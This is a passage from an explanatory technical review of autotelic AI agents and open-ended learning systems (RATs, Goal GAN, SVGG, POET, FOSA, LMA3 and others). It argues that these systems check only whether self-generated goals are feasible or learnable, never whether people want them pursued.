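# Feasibility checks as the only filter on goals that AI agents set for themselves

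## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

An autotelic agent is an AI agent that generates its own goals, pursues them and scores its own success. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take the word from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). For most AI systems, a person supplies the task and usually also the reward or test that determines whether the system has done it. Roboticists have been building agents that don't need a person to supply these since the 2000s, partly to model how children learn through play and partly because a machine that practises before anyone gives it work may already have useful skills when the work comes. Language models have made such agents much easier to build, because a model can write a new goal as a sentence and then write the code to pursue it.

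The related term "open-ended system" is broader. It covers any system meant to keep producing new and learnable goals, skills or artifacts without a fixed end point. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that what counts as "new" and "learnable" depends on the observer.

### A robot that invents its own practice

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), a system in which several language-model agents jointly control a simulated household robot by writing programs for it. During a play phase, the robot gets no instructions. The paper traces round 15 of one run from start to finish.

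The robot's camera shows a blue spray bottle, a black cloth, a brown tissue box, a toilet and a white cabinet. The software excludes the toilet because the robot can't reach it. A language model, the goal generator, then receives the four remaining objects, a list of 22 skills and a record of the last ten attempts. It proposes five goals: push the cabinet's top drawer closed, pull the drawer further out, pick up the cloth, put the cloth in the drawer, and lift the tissue box straight up.

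A compatibility check then filters out "pick up the cloth" because the simulator's configuration doesn't support that interaction. It keeps "put the cloth in the drawer", though it is hard to see how the robot could do that without picking up the cloth.

RATs then selects among the survivors by multiplying two numbers. One is novelty, which falls as the robot repeats the same combination of object and skill. The other is $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is a cautious estimate of how reliably the robot performs the skills that the goal needs. This expression is zero when $r$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at $r=0.5$, so it favours goals that the robot sometimes manages. All the scored candidates were equally novel, so their scores differed only because of $r$. The robot's lifting routine, which the tissue box task needs, had worked 5 times in 12. RATs lowers that rate from 0.42 to 0.19 so that a few lucky successes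 don't count as competence, and the task scores $4 \times 0.19 \times 0.81 \approx 0.62$. The two drawer tasks, at $r=0.9$, score 0.36. Putting the cloth in the drawer needs a skill the robot lacks, and scores 0.19.

The robot tries to lift the tissue box. The solver, the part of an agent that attempts the proposed goals, here consists of a planner, a code writer and several checkers. After each attempt, a function or model called the success detector decides whether the agent has achieved the goal. RATs reads the simulator's internal state where it can and otherwise uses a custom check or a model's visual judgement. The robot fails four times, apparently because it grips the box off-centre.

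The last step is learning. A success would have added reusable code to the robot's skill library, but after the failures the system drafted a new helper routine that centres the gripper on the object. Agents that train a neural network often learn more from a failure through hindsight relabelling, which means training on past experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal, usually one it happened to reach. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learner that tries to push an object right but pushes it left, and so learns how to push things left.

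The selection rule produced more useful skills than choosing practice tasks at random. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler agent the skills that RATs had learned in play, and its success rate rose from 23.2% to 32.3%. With skills from the same amount of practice on randomly chosen tasks, the rate rose only to 24.7%.

No step in round 15 tests whether lifting a tissue box is useful to anyone. The closest step is a code checker that rejects invalid or unsafe patterns, such as unbounded loops, in the program that pursues the goal, but it doesn't examine the goal itself.

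### Validity, feasibility and desirability

Three properties of a goal are easy to run together here. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, separated two of them while building a system in which one network sets goals for another. A goal has validity if any policy at all (any rule for choosing actions) could achieve it with non-zero probability. Its feasibility is the probability that the present agent achieves it from where it stands. In symbols, with $\pi$ for a policy and $s$ for the starting situation,

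$$\text{valid}(g) \iff \exists\,\pi:\ P(\text{success}\mid g,\pi,s)>0, \qquad f(g)=P(\text{success}\mid g,\pi_{\text{now}},s).$$

Practice can raise $f$. It can't make an invalid goal valid; that takes a different body or a different world.

A goal is desirable if the people the agent serves or affects would want the agent to pursue it. Desirability covers both usefulness and harmlessness, and neither formula includes it.

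A goal can be valid for a robot but beyond its current ability, or it can be invalid however much the robot trains. If bolts hold the toilet to the floor of the robot's room, "carry the toilet to the window" is invalid for this robot, and training won't change that. "Lift the tissue box" is almost certainly valid, since the same routine has lifted other things, but the robot that tried it in round 15 wasn't yet able to do it.

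With enough practice, a robot could probably "balance the spray bottle upside down on the tissue box", but the household would have no use for the result. A goal with a useless result can still be worthwhile as practice. Earlier in the same run, RATs had lifted a sandal and a clothes iron for no one's benefit, and some of the later test tasks required picking things up. So whether a goal is desirable depends on the value of pursuing it, including as practice, and not just on the end state. Whether the bottle trick would teach the robot anything worthwhile depends on what people will later want from it, which we can't learn from its success rate.

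The clothes iron also shows how an achievable goal can be harmful. RATs lifted it on the first try. Setting it down on the black cloth would take only a little more skill, and the arm movements would be the same with the iron switched on. Nothing burns in the simulator, but a robot could achieve the same goal in a house and start a fire. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) gives less dramatic examples: a robot left to explore might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room.

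### Learning progress and learnability

Most designers have the agent choose goals using quantities derived from feasibility, because an agent that always chose the most feasible goals would spend its time on what it can already do.

Learnability here is highest for goals that the solver achieves sometimes but not always. The $4r(1-r)$ term in RATs is one measure of it. Designers who train the goal generator itself can give it a learnability reward for proposing such goals.

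Learning progress is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal:

$$\text{LP}(g)=\hat f_{\text{recent}}(g)-\hat f_{\text{earlier}}(g).$$

Forestier and colleagues use imaginary learning curves to explain how learning progress guides an agent's choice of goals. The agent improves at different speeds on three achievable goals, so it first practises the one on which it improves fastest and moves on as that curve flattens. On a fourth goal, its competence never changes. A fifth is unreachable, such as moving an object that the robot can't influence, and the measured progress on it is noisy but low. The agent leaves both alone. This matters because, in their setup, the agent doesn't know at the outset which goals are achievable. Many systems use the absolute value of learning progress, so the agent also returns to goals on which it is getting worse.

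The two measures differ most when the environment is noisy. If a goal's outcome depends on a coin toss, the agent will succeed about half the time however much it practices, so $4r(1-r)$ gives the goal nearly the top score, while learning progress stays around zero. Colas and colleagues point out this weakness of intermediate-difficulty measures and recommend learning progress as a remedy.

Neither quantity measures whether a goal is worth pursuing, because both are calculated only from a record of successes and failures. If lifting a cold iron and lifting a hot iron succeed equally often, they get the same score, and no amount of data on success will distinguish them. The scores can also favor a less useful goal. In round 15, closing the drawer may be the only goal a household would ask for, but it lost to the tissue box because the robot was already good at closing the drawer. This is a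 problem only if the rule must decide what is worth doing as well as how to allocate practice.

### Why feasibility tends to become the only filter

The main reason is that an agent produces feasibility labels just by attempting goals, which it would do anyway. Each attempt succeeds or fails, and that outcome is a training example for predicting feasibility. The feasibility predictor of Racanière and colleagues learns from the solver's results in this way.

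Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Find Something You Can't Do* how little human effort a physical robot now needs to set its own goals. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) identifies which of eight tabletop tasks are possible in the current scene. A sampling rule favours the tasks with the lowest success rate over the last 20 attempts. After each attempt, the model compares photographs from before and after and returns a yes or no on whether the task succeeded. The system uses that answer as the reward for learning and to update the success record. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts. People stepped in 30 times, mostly to rescue dropped objects, and supplied no success labels during the run. Across five runs, the average success rate, as judged by humans, rose from 55% to 71.9%. Errors in the model's success labels would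 have corrupted both the reward and the success record, but the chosen model agreed with the human labels on all 100 image pairs in a test set.

What an agent has achieved shows which goals are feasible, but not which are desirable. For example, a photograph can show that an iron has been lifted, but somebody has to supply the information about whether people wanted it lifted, by stating purposes, giving feedback or writing rules. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that decided entirely on its own, with no regard for human needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous", and they propose letting people influence its choice of goals through teaching. Racanière and colleagues offer a way to steer their goal generator towards desired goals, but it works only where the designer already knows the distribution of goals that people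 want. An agent can also learn that a goal is infeasible by trying it and failing, which usually does little damage, whereas it would have to do harm to learn in the same way that a goal is harmful.

Another reason is that simple set-ups hide the lack of a desirability check, meaning any rule, model or human judgement that accepts, rejects or ranks goals by desirability. FIND has no explicit check of this kind and hardly needs one, because people wrote its task library in advance, with tasks such as putting the cube in the bowl and hanging the mug on the mug tree. Whoever chose those tasks had already judged their desirability. Fang and colleagues name, as future work, robots that discover new practice opportunities instead of choosing from a fixed library. If the library were removed and the rest of the system stayed the same, the feasibility test would remain but the human judgement would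 be lost, even if nobody had decided to remove it.

Baldassarre and colleagues similarly observe that researchers have mostly trained open-ended robots in simplified laboratory settings with few things to learn, where whatever the robot learns will probably match what a user later asks for. In a real building, the number of learnable things is practically unlimited, so a match depends on luck. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) addresses the same concern, that such robots may waste time on things irrelevant to their users, and tests a remedy in simulations that mix objects relevant to the user's purpose with distractors.

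A feasibility verifier estimates a proposed goal's validity or feasibility and accepts or rejects the goal on that basis. It is the sole gatekeeper when it is the only filter a goal must pass before the agent pursues it.

### When this is a reasonable choice

Sometimes a designer should check only whether an agent's goals are feasible, not whether they are desirable. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding assistants controlled simulated bodies on a small digital island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task. The agents stacked blocks, spelled a name in cubes and set up games of bowling. One threw the island's only ring into the ocean and then built a heart out of blocks in its memory. None of this could hurt anyone, because the researchers had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, and the island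 returned to its starting state every hour, which also restored the ring.

Screening goals for worth would have had a drawback in that setting. When Cloos and colleagues later tested the agents on four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, those that had spent thirty hours on the island generally beat newcomers. Some had also found an effective technique that the simulator's designers didn't know was possible, so nobody could have put it on a list of approved activities beforehand.

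The choice is sound there because the world is closed off from the outside, mistakes don't last, and people look at what the agents have learned before anything depends on it. RATs mostly meets the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues did load skills from simulated play onto a physical robot, but by then they had switched off the goal generator and were setting the tasks themselves.

An agent that invents goals in someone's home, or on a computer with access to other people's systems, lacks that protection. Its loop can be identical to the one that ran harmlessly on the island, with the same feasibility verifier working equally well. What fails when the feasibility check is also the only check on whether the agent should pursue a goal?

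## How simulated agents and robots generate goals, and what is checked

Designers have used similar names for feasibility checks that measure quite different things and therefore let different goals through. Most of the designs now used in robots derive from a few papers on reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error with a reward) published between 2017 and 2023. None of the methods in those papers tests whether a goal is worth pursuing. Their designers had mostly settled that beforehand by choosing the set of possible goals, such as positions on a table, and this was usually enough in a simulator or a laboratory.

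### Goals imagined from past observations

An agent can draw its goals from a model of what it has already seen. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, did this for robot arms that work from camera images, and called the method RIG. The robot first explores with a simple policy and records what its camera sees. A variational autoencoder then trains on the recordings. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and learns to rebuild the image from it. RIG fits a bell curve to the codes of the recorded images and draws a new code, $z_g$, from that curve. This code is the goal. While the robot pursues it, the reward at each step is

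$$r=-\lVert z-z_g\rVert,$$

where $z$ is the code of the current camera image, so the reward rises as the robot's view approaches the imagined one.

RIG doesn't filter these goals. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG assumes the robot can reach every state in its dataset at any time. Suppose the recordings show a red block on some days and a blue block on others. RIG can then set a goal that shows the blue block when only the red one is on the table, and the robot can't reach that goal by pushing the red block. A later version therefore generates goals that fit the scene in front of the robot.

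RIG also imagines objects that float in mid-air or sink into solid surfaces. Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, added two explicit scores to deal with this. Their system draws a batch of candidate codes and chooses among them so that a code's overall chance of becoming the goal follows

$$\text{chance}\ \propto\ \text{typicality}\times\text{plausibility}\times\text{reachability}.$$

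Typicality is how likely the code is under the model of past images, plausibility measures whether the imagined scene obeys physics, and reachability estimates whether the robot can get there from its present state. In three simulated tasks, the robot ended up nearer to its goals than with RIG, with the final distance falling from RIG's 0.22 to about 0.10 in reaching, from 0.11 to 0.04 in pushing, and from 0.13 to 0.07 in picking and placing. The new system also has a different image model, so the filter may account for only part of the improvement. The version of RIG that takes account of the scene did worse than plain RIG on all three tasks, so making goals more reachable doesn't guarantee better learning.

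Because the three terms multiply, a zero in any of them rules out a goal, but none of them measures what people want. If the robot knocked over a glass while recording, a knocked-over glass is typical of past images, physically sound and easy to reach. People control goals in such a system mainly by choosing what the robot may do while it records.

### Goal GAN and its success-rate band

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's record of success instead of resemblance to the past. One of their agents is a simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze, and a goal is a spot on the floor. Write $R^g(\pi_i)$ for the probability that the policy in training round $i$ reaches goal $g$ within the time limit, which is the goal's feasibility. Their method, Goal GAN, aims for "goals of intermediate difficulty":

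$$\text{GOID}_i=\{g:\ R_{\min}\le R^g(\pi_i)\le R_{\max}\},\qquad R_{\min}=0.1,\quad R_{\max}=0.9.$$

Below the band, the agent hardly ever gets a reward to learn from. Above it, there is little left to learn.

The proposer is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into goals, and a discriminator learns to distinguish goals inside the band from everything else. After each round of practice, Goal GAN calculates the fraction of attempts that succeeded on each goal. It labels the goal 1 if that fraction lies in the band and 0 otherwise, and trains the discriminator on these labels. It then trains the generator to produce goals that the discriminator can't distinguish from those labelled 1.

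Suppose the ant reaches three spots in the maze with probabilities 0.02, 0.4 and 0.97. If these rates are known, the second spot gets the label 1 as a goal because its rate is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the other two get the label 0.

The agent doesn't know these rates, so Florensa and colleagues estimate them, for most goals from at most four attempts. With four attempts the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a goal is in the band exactly when the ant has succeeded at least once and failed at least once. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $1-p^4-(1-p)^4$.

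| True success rate | Correct label | Chance of label 1 after four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 11% |

So the filter approves the nearly hopeless goal about one time in thirteen and rejects the suitable one about one time in six. This also explains why Florensa and colleagues could set $R_{\min}$ anywhere between 0 and 0.25, and $R_{\max}$ anywhere between 0.75 and 1, with almost no effect. A range of "0.1 to 0.9" in a configuration file is hard to interpret without the number of attempts used for each estimate. With one attempt, no goal can get label 1, because the measured success rate is always 0 or 1. With two attempts, the chance of label 1 is $2p(1-p)$, which has the same shape as the $4r(1-r)$ score in RATs, the household robot system that chose to lift a tissue box.

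In Goal GAN, the agent practises on whatever goals the generator produces, without a check beforehand, and the labels only influence later proposals. In the maze, about 20% of the generated goals were in the target difficulty band, and the ant attempted the others anyway. In simulation, this only takes time, but a system controlling a machine that can break things would need to reject unsuitable goals before the agent tries them.

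The method allocated practice well. The ant learned to reach more of the maze than it did with goals drawn uniformly. It did nearly as well as with an idealised version that drew goals at random and kept only those in the target difficulty band, which took far more attempts. Florensa and colleagues define the ant's overall objective separately, as its average success over goals drawn uniformly from the goal space, so every reachable spot counts the same. They note that any other distribution could be used instead. A designer who cared more about some spots than others could therefore give those spots more weight.

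Engineers still use a band of success rates to adjust the difficulty of goals. In *Prepare to Turn* (2026), a four-legged robot learns to run through a sequence of targets. When it reaches more than 80% of recent targets, the software allows sharper turns and more varied distances, and when the rate drops below 20%, it makes the course easier. The software adjusts the whole distribution of goals and never rejects individual goals.

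*Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) concerns robots that bend things like cables into shape. Its software takes candidate shapes from past experience, simulates attempts at each in a learned model of the task, and keeps those whose final predicted error is slightly above the threshold for success, so the robot doesn't have to attempt a goal to rate it. The software then favours the goals on which the model's predictions vary most, since the model should learn most from them, but their ratings are also the least reliable.

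All these bands depend on what counts as success. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the Goal GAN framework in which the agent learns this too. A network estimates how many steps separate two states, and the agent has reached its goal when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. If the network trains on the agent's own behaviour, its estimates shift as the agent changes, and the region that counts as success can expand even though the threshold stays the same. A goal's measured success rate could then rise without any gain in skill. Training the network on the movements of a separate, random policy helps, because that policy doesn't change.

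### A separate estimate of validity

An agent that has never achieved a goal may not be ready for it, or the goal may be impossible. Goal GAN gives both cases the label 0. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the two things separately. Their method, SVGG, aims to draw goals from

$$p_{\text{goals}}(g)\ \propto\ p_{\text{skills}}(g)\cdot p_{\text{valid}}(g).$$

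For $p_{\text{skills}}$, a neural network learns from recent successes and failures to predict the agent's chance of achieving a goal, and a second function gives high scores to goals with intermediate chances. For $p_{\text{valid}}$, SVGG fits a one-class support vector machine to an archive of every state the agent has reached. This standard tool draws a boundary around a set of examples when there are no counterexamples. The idea of scoring validity comes from the setter-solver system of Racanière and colleagues, which used a different technique.

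The proposer is a set of 100 candidate goals. At each update, every candidate moves through the goal space towards regions where $p_{\text{goals}}$ is high, while its neighbours repel it so that the candidates don't all gather in one place. The agent practises on candidates picked at random from the set.

To test what each factor contributes, Castanet and colleagues compared the full method with one variant that dropped $p_{\text{valid}}$ and another that dropped $p_{\text{skills}}$. They ran all three in mazes and on simulated robot arms with obstacles, and measured the share of valid goals the agent could achieve by the end. The full method beat both variants. The variant that kept only $p_{\text{valid}}$ did fairly well but had no way to concentrate goals on the places where the agent was struggling.

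The other variant suffers because its success predictor has no training data on regions that the agent has never reached. Its output there is a guess, and a guess in the middle of the range looks just like a prediction for a goal of ideal difficulty, so the predictor can't reliably exclude impossible goals without help. In a related test, Castanet and colleagues directed the candidate goals toward sparsely visited regions with nothing to keep them among reachable goals, and most of the candidates ended up invalid.

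Still, $p_{\text{valid}}$ measures how familiar a goal is to the agent. The earlier definition of validity was whether any policy could achieve the goal. A spot at the far end of the maze scores low until the agent has been near it, even if the route is easy. If someone later walls off a familiar spot, the archive still raises its score.

SVGG can recover from some of these errors. When walls appeared during training, the success predictor kept rating the affected goals as mastered. But once no goals of medium difficulty were left to attract the candidates, they spread over the whole familiar region, and some landed behind the new walls. The agent therefore attempted goals that were still rated as mastered and failed. The predictor learned from these failures, and practice shifted to the goals that had become hard. Castanet and colleagues prove that this will happen under certain assumptions,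 one of which is that the validity estimate is accurate. In their experiments, SVGG's performance recovered, while Goal GAN and another rival, MEGA, stayed below their earlier level.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well Goal GAN works without a validity term. Florensa and colleagues tested it on a point moving in up to six dimensions, where only about 0.02% of the space was reachable, and found that it kept its goals within that part. Castanet and colleagues found it the least efficient of the established methods they tried, and think its generator often produced goals outside the reachable area. The reachable part in Florensa's test was a single smooth region, whereas Castanet's mazes are full of walls that the agent can't see, which may account for much of the difference. On tasks without such barriers, SVGG had little advantage over its rivals.

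### Practising where progress is fastest

Forestier and colleagues give each object in a scene its own space of goals, such as the positions to which the robot might move it. The robot chooses an object on which its learning progress is high, then a target for that object. It finds the past movement whose result came closest to that target, varies it slightly, and tries the new version. It records what happened to everything in the scene, so that hindsight relabelling can use the result for goals involving other objects.

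One experiment used a simulated arm and 15 objects. The arm can't influence 10 of them, including a cat and a dog that wander at random. Another experiment used a physical humanoid robot, which learned to push joysticks that control a second robot. The second robot can knock a ball that sets off lights and sounds. Other robots moved at random nearby as distractions. Learning progress is meant to steer the agent away from all these distractors. Without distractors, choosing an object at random sometimes worked about as well as using learning progress.

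A third test world, built in the game Minecraft, contains a different kind of distractor. The agent can find a pickaxe, which breaks the blocks between the agent and a cart, and a shovel, which Forestier and colleagues say "is of no use". The agent can still make real progress in learning to move the shovel, so the measure does not exclude it. People can tell that only the pickaxe is useful because they know about the cart.

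Learning progress is also measured for each object rather than each goal. If "moving the iron" is one goal space, putting the iron back on its stand and putting it face down on a cloth share one score, and once the robot has chosen the iron, no further test separates them. The claim that a system "filters goals by learning progress" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many goals share each score.

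Several systems adjust the measure so that the agent doesn't keep polishing what it can already do. Colas and colleagues describe one that ranks goals by

$$v=(1-\text{SR})\times\text{LP},$$

where SR is the success rate and LP is the absolute learning progress. A goal that has gone from 0.2 to 0.4 gets $0.6\times0.2=0.12$. One that has gone from 0.7 to 0.9 has improved by the same amount and gets only 0.02. For agents built on language models, MAGELLAN (2025) replaces such running averages with a learned prediction of progress.

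Learning progress may not be worth using where chance plays little part. When Florensa and colleagues used it instead of the success band on their ant tasks, learning was very similar but took more attempts, because the agent has to measure its ability on each goal before and after training.

### Goals set by an opponent

In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, the proposer is another agent in the same world. This agent, Alice, acts for a while and stops. The other agent, Bob, must then either repeat what Alice did or undo it. If they take $t_A$ and $t_B$ steps, the rewards are

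$$R_B=-\gamma\,t_B,\qquad R_A=\gamma\,\max(0,\ t_B-t_A),$$

with $\gamma$ a scaling constant. Alice gains most from tasks that take Alice little time and Bob a lot. As Bob improves, old tasks stop paying and Alice has to find new ones.

There is no separate validity check, because Alice has just shown that the task is possible, at least for a Bob who has the same body and starts from the same place. This guarantee can fail in the version where Bob must undo what Alice did. Alice can break a plate in one movement, but Bob can't mend it in any number of steps, so the formula gives Alice a very high reward for irreversible damage. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used that version only in worlds where actions are nearly reversible, and anyone who uses the reward needs the same restriction.

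*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) notes that in the original experiments Bob alternated between self-play and practice on one target task, which a person had chosen. In 2021, in work on robotic manipulation, OpenAI added training in which Bob imitates Alice, and tested Bob on tasks that neither had practised. Critics mostly object to the amount of training the method requires and to its instability. Florensa and colleagues point out that Alice needs as much training as Bob, and Castanet and colleagues report that the balance between the two is hard to maintain and that Alice tends to miss useful areas.

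Pappalardo's own system, ULEE, combines an opponent with a band. A search policy explores a simulated grid world and earns a reward for reaching states that would be hard goals for the learner. A second network predicts the difficulty $d$ of each candidate, defined as the learner's failure rate after it has had several episodes to adapt. ULEE then picks at random among the candidates with

$$LB\le d(g)\le UB.$$

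If no candidate falls between the bounds, the code picks at random from all of them. This fallback is sensible for practice in a grid world, since the agent has to do something, but in a filter used for safety it would disable the filter whenever every proposal had failed.

The word "desirability" can also mislead. When Pappalardo writes that earlier work "evaluates goal desirability based on immediate performance", the word means suitability for practice. A paper or code base can therefore include a variable called desirability without testing whether anyone wants the goal pursued.

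### Changing the world as well as the goal

The task can also stay the same while its surroundings change. POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker that trains on it. From time to time it alters existing courses at random to make new ones, and tries a walker on each. A new course has to meet a minimal criterion to join the population: the walker's score must lie between a lower and an upper limit,

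$$s_{\min}\le E_{\text{new}}(\theta)\le s_{\max},$$

where $E_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ is the score on the new course of a walker with parameters $\theta$. Among the courses that qualify, POET prefers those least like the ones it has seen.

POET uses a difficulty band like Goal GAN's, but applies it to a score instead of a success rate and rejects outright any course that is too easy or too hard, before any walker trains on it. It can do without other tests because its designers decided in advance what a course could contain, and a wider gap in the ground is harmless in a simulator. A later system, OMNI (2023), adds a test for worth by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting.

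Yu and Liu (2026), in *Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery*, generate the task and the surroundings together. Their system, FOSA, assembles a short formal description of a task, for example a four-legged robot that must hold a given speed on a slippery 20-degree ramp. Fixed rules reject descriptions that the simulator or the robot can't support. A language model turns the rest into simulations, a fresh policy trains on each, and FOSA compares the success rate before training, $J_0$, with the rate afterwards, $J$:

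$$F=4J(1-J)\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,J-J_0)}{J}.$$

When the robot has improved, $J$ cancels and leaves $F=4(1-J)(J-J_0)$. This is the older $(1-\text{SR})\times\text{LP}$ rule multiplied by 4 and limited to improvements. A task on which $J$ rises from 0 to 0.5 scores 1, and one on which it rises from 0.4 to 0.5 scores 0.2. The coin toss, which gets the top score under the $4r(1-r)$ rule, scores 0 here because the robot doesn't improve at it.

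FOSA adds a bonus for novelty, subtracts a small penalty for long descriptions, and trains its generator to produce each task with a probability that grows exponentially with the total. Other things being equal, the generator becomes about 3,000 times as likely to produce a task with $F=1$ as one with $F=0$. After 256 practice tasks per robot, a single policy trained on the results outperformed policies from rival methods on unseen simulated tasks, with an average normalised reward of 0.83 against 0.63 for the best established method. Results on physical robots were uneven. The four-legged robot crawled through a tunnel in all six trials but never balanced on a barrier.

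Yu and Liu don't use the language model to decide which tasks to retain, because tasks that sound easy can be physically hard. Their robot hand never learned to turn a simple cube, yet it turned a ball of similar size in more than half of the tasks. That is a good reason not to rely on a language model to judge feasibility. But using a model to select sensible tasks may also have been the only part of such a system with any connection to what people want, and a score based on learnability, novelty and brevity doesn't replace it. Yu and Liu leave automatic safety filtering of generated tasks to future work. They ran their generator only in simulation, and on the physical robots they limited joint speed and had an operator keep a hand on an emergency stop.

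### An audit table

Whoever writes the goal space always judges which goals are worth pursuing, even if the system has no step for that judgement. In ULEE, a hand-written function turns each state of the world into a goal by counting the objects on the grid or recording where everything is. Pappalardo is unusually open in saying that this function "encodes an inductive bias into which behaviors are worth mastering". The designers of purpose-directed robots also make this judgement explicit, and they let users state it. Descriptions of the filter in most other systems don't mention it, so the last column of the table below needs the most care to fill in. The bottom row lists the questions to ask about a new system.

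| Method | Proposer | Filter | Training signal | Test of worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIG | Model of past camera images | None; later versions score physics and reachability | Images from the robot's own exploration | None |
| Goal GAN | Adversarial generator | Success rate from 0.1 to 0.9, applied only to later proposals | Recent attempts, at most four for most goals | None; every reachable goal counts equally |
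| SVGG | 100 moving candidate goals | Medium predicted success, multiplied by familiarity | Recent outcomes and an archive of reached states | None; every valid goal counts equally |
| Learning progress | Targets for one object at a time | Recent change in competence, averaged over the object | Distance between target and result | None; the useless shovel passes |
| Asymmetric self-play | A rival agent, Alice | Alice has done it, and Bob takes longer | Steps taken by each agent | None within self-play |
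| ULEE | A policy that searches for hard goals | Predicted difficulty between two bounds; any candidate if none qualifies | One multi-episode practice run per goal | None, apart from the hand-written goal space |
| POET | Random changes to existing courses | Score between two limits, then novelty | Trial runs on the new course | None; designers chose the types of obstacle |
| FOSA | Learned builder of task descriptions | Fixed rules, then learnability, novelty and brevity | Success before and after training | None |
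| New system | Can it propose goals that nobody has listed? | Does it act before the attempt, and on single goals or groups? What happens when nothing passes? | What decides success, and from how many attempts? | Which person, rule or model can reject a goal that the agent could achieve? |

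## How language-model agents generate tasks for themselves, and what is checked

A language model can propose any goal that can be written as a sentence or a program, so it isn't limited to a goal space that a person wrote beforehand. Instead of restricting goals to such a space, researchers who let language models set them have mostly relied on testing whether the goals are achievable.

### A kitchen with no assigned tasks

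*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) presents LMA3, an agent that acts in a text-only simulated kitchen. The kitchen holds potatoes, apples, a knife, an oven and a dishwasher. The agent gets 25 moves per episode and no list of goals.

ChatGPT does three jobs in this system. After each episode, it reads the record of what happened and describes in plain language up to ten goals that the agent reached (hindsight relabelling). Once the agent has some practice, ChatGPT also proposes new goals and splits each into two to four subgoals chosen from a list of things the agent has done before. Finally, it uses the same record to judge whether the agent succeeded.

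The evidence that a goal is achievable comes mostly from what agents have already done. A relabelled goal has already been achieved, provided its description is right. Each part of a newly proposed goal has worked before, but nothing tests whether the parts work together. For example, an agent that has eaten an apple and roasted an apple could propose eating an apple and then roasting it, which is impossible.

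The success detector does not learn from kitchen data, since ChatGPT's weights stay fixed. When Colas and colleagues compared its outputs with human labels on 100 episodes, it labeled 9% of the real successes as failures and 9% of the real failures as successes. At those rates, if the agent achieves a goal in one attempt out of ten, almost half of the reported successes on that goal would be false.

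LMA3 does contain something close to a test of worth. Colas and colleagues use the language model as a "(crude) model of human interests", and in their relabelling prompt they ask it for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" things the agent did. This approach partly works. They wrote 69 goals that a person might care about in that kitchen, such as slicing a yellow potato, and didn't show them to the agent. After training, they searched the agent's stored action sequences and found ones that achieved 98% of those goals. The agent had also collected about 9,000 goal descriptions, which included "waste food" and packing potatoes and apples in the dishwasher. Both are arguably interesting, but nobody in a real kitchen would want them, and LMA3 has no later step that could reject them.

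### Goals written as code

When a goal is written in plain language, something has to judge whether the agent achieved it, and that judge makes mistakes. One alternative is to have the model write each goal as a reward function, a short program that computes from the state of the world whether the agent has succeeded. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* describes an agent whose language model writes reward functions using estimates of how learnable and how difficult they are. The agent then picks among them by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher proportion of its goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI that also writes its tasks as code.

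Apart from bugs, the code defines what counts as success, but it doesn't show whether success is useful. A function that returns 1 when the potato is in the fridge differs by one word from one that returns 1 when it is in the bin, and an agent could learn either task. The comparison with OMNI-EPIC doesn't measure usefulness either, because a generator that produced only useless but learnable tasks would get a perfect score.

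Programming puzzles suit this approach because a computer can check a solution with little computation. In *Codeplay* (2023), a language model earns rewards for puzzles that are new and suitably hard for a solver, and the designer can adjust the reward to favor novelty or difficulty. *ACES* has a model write Python puzzles that cover a wide range of skills, such as string manipulation. It rates a puzzle as harder the less often a fixed model, Llama-3-70B, solves it. Variety keeps a generator from repeating itself, but it doesn't ensure that the puzzles are useful.

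### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a full training loop in which one language model proposes problems, solves them, and learns from doing both. No person supplies practice problems. The loop can start from a single trivial program that returns its input.

Every task is built around a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest. With the input [3, 8, 5], the output is 5. Hiding one of the three parts gives three types of task:

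- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
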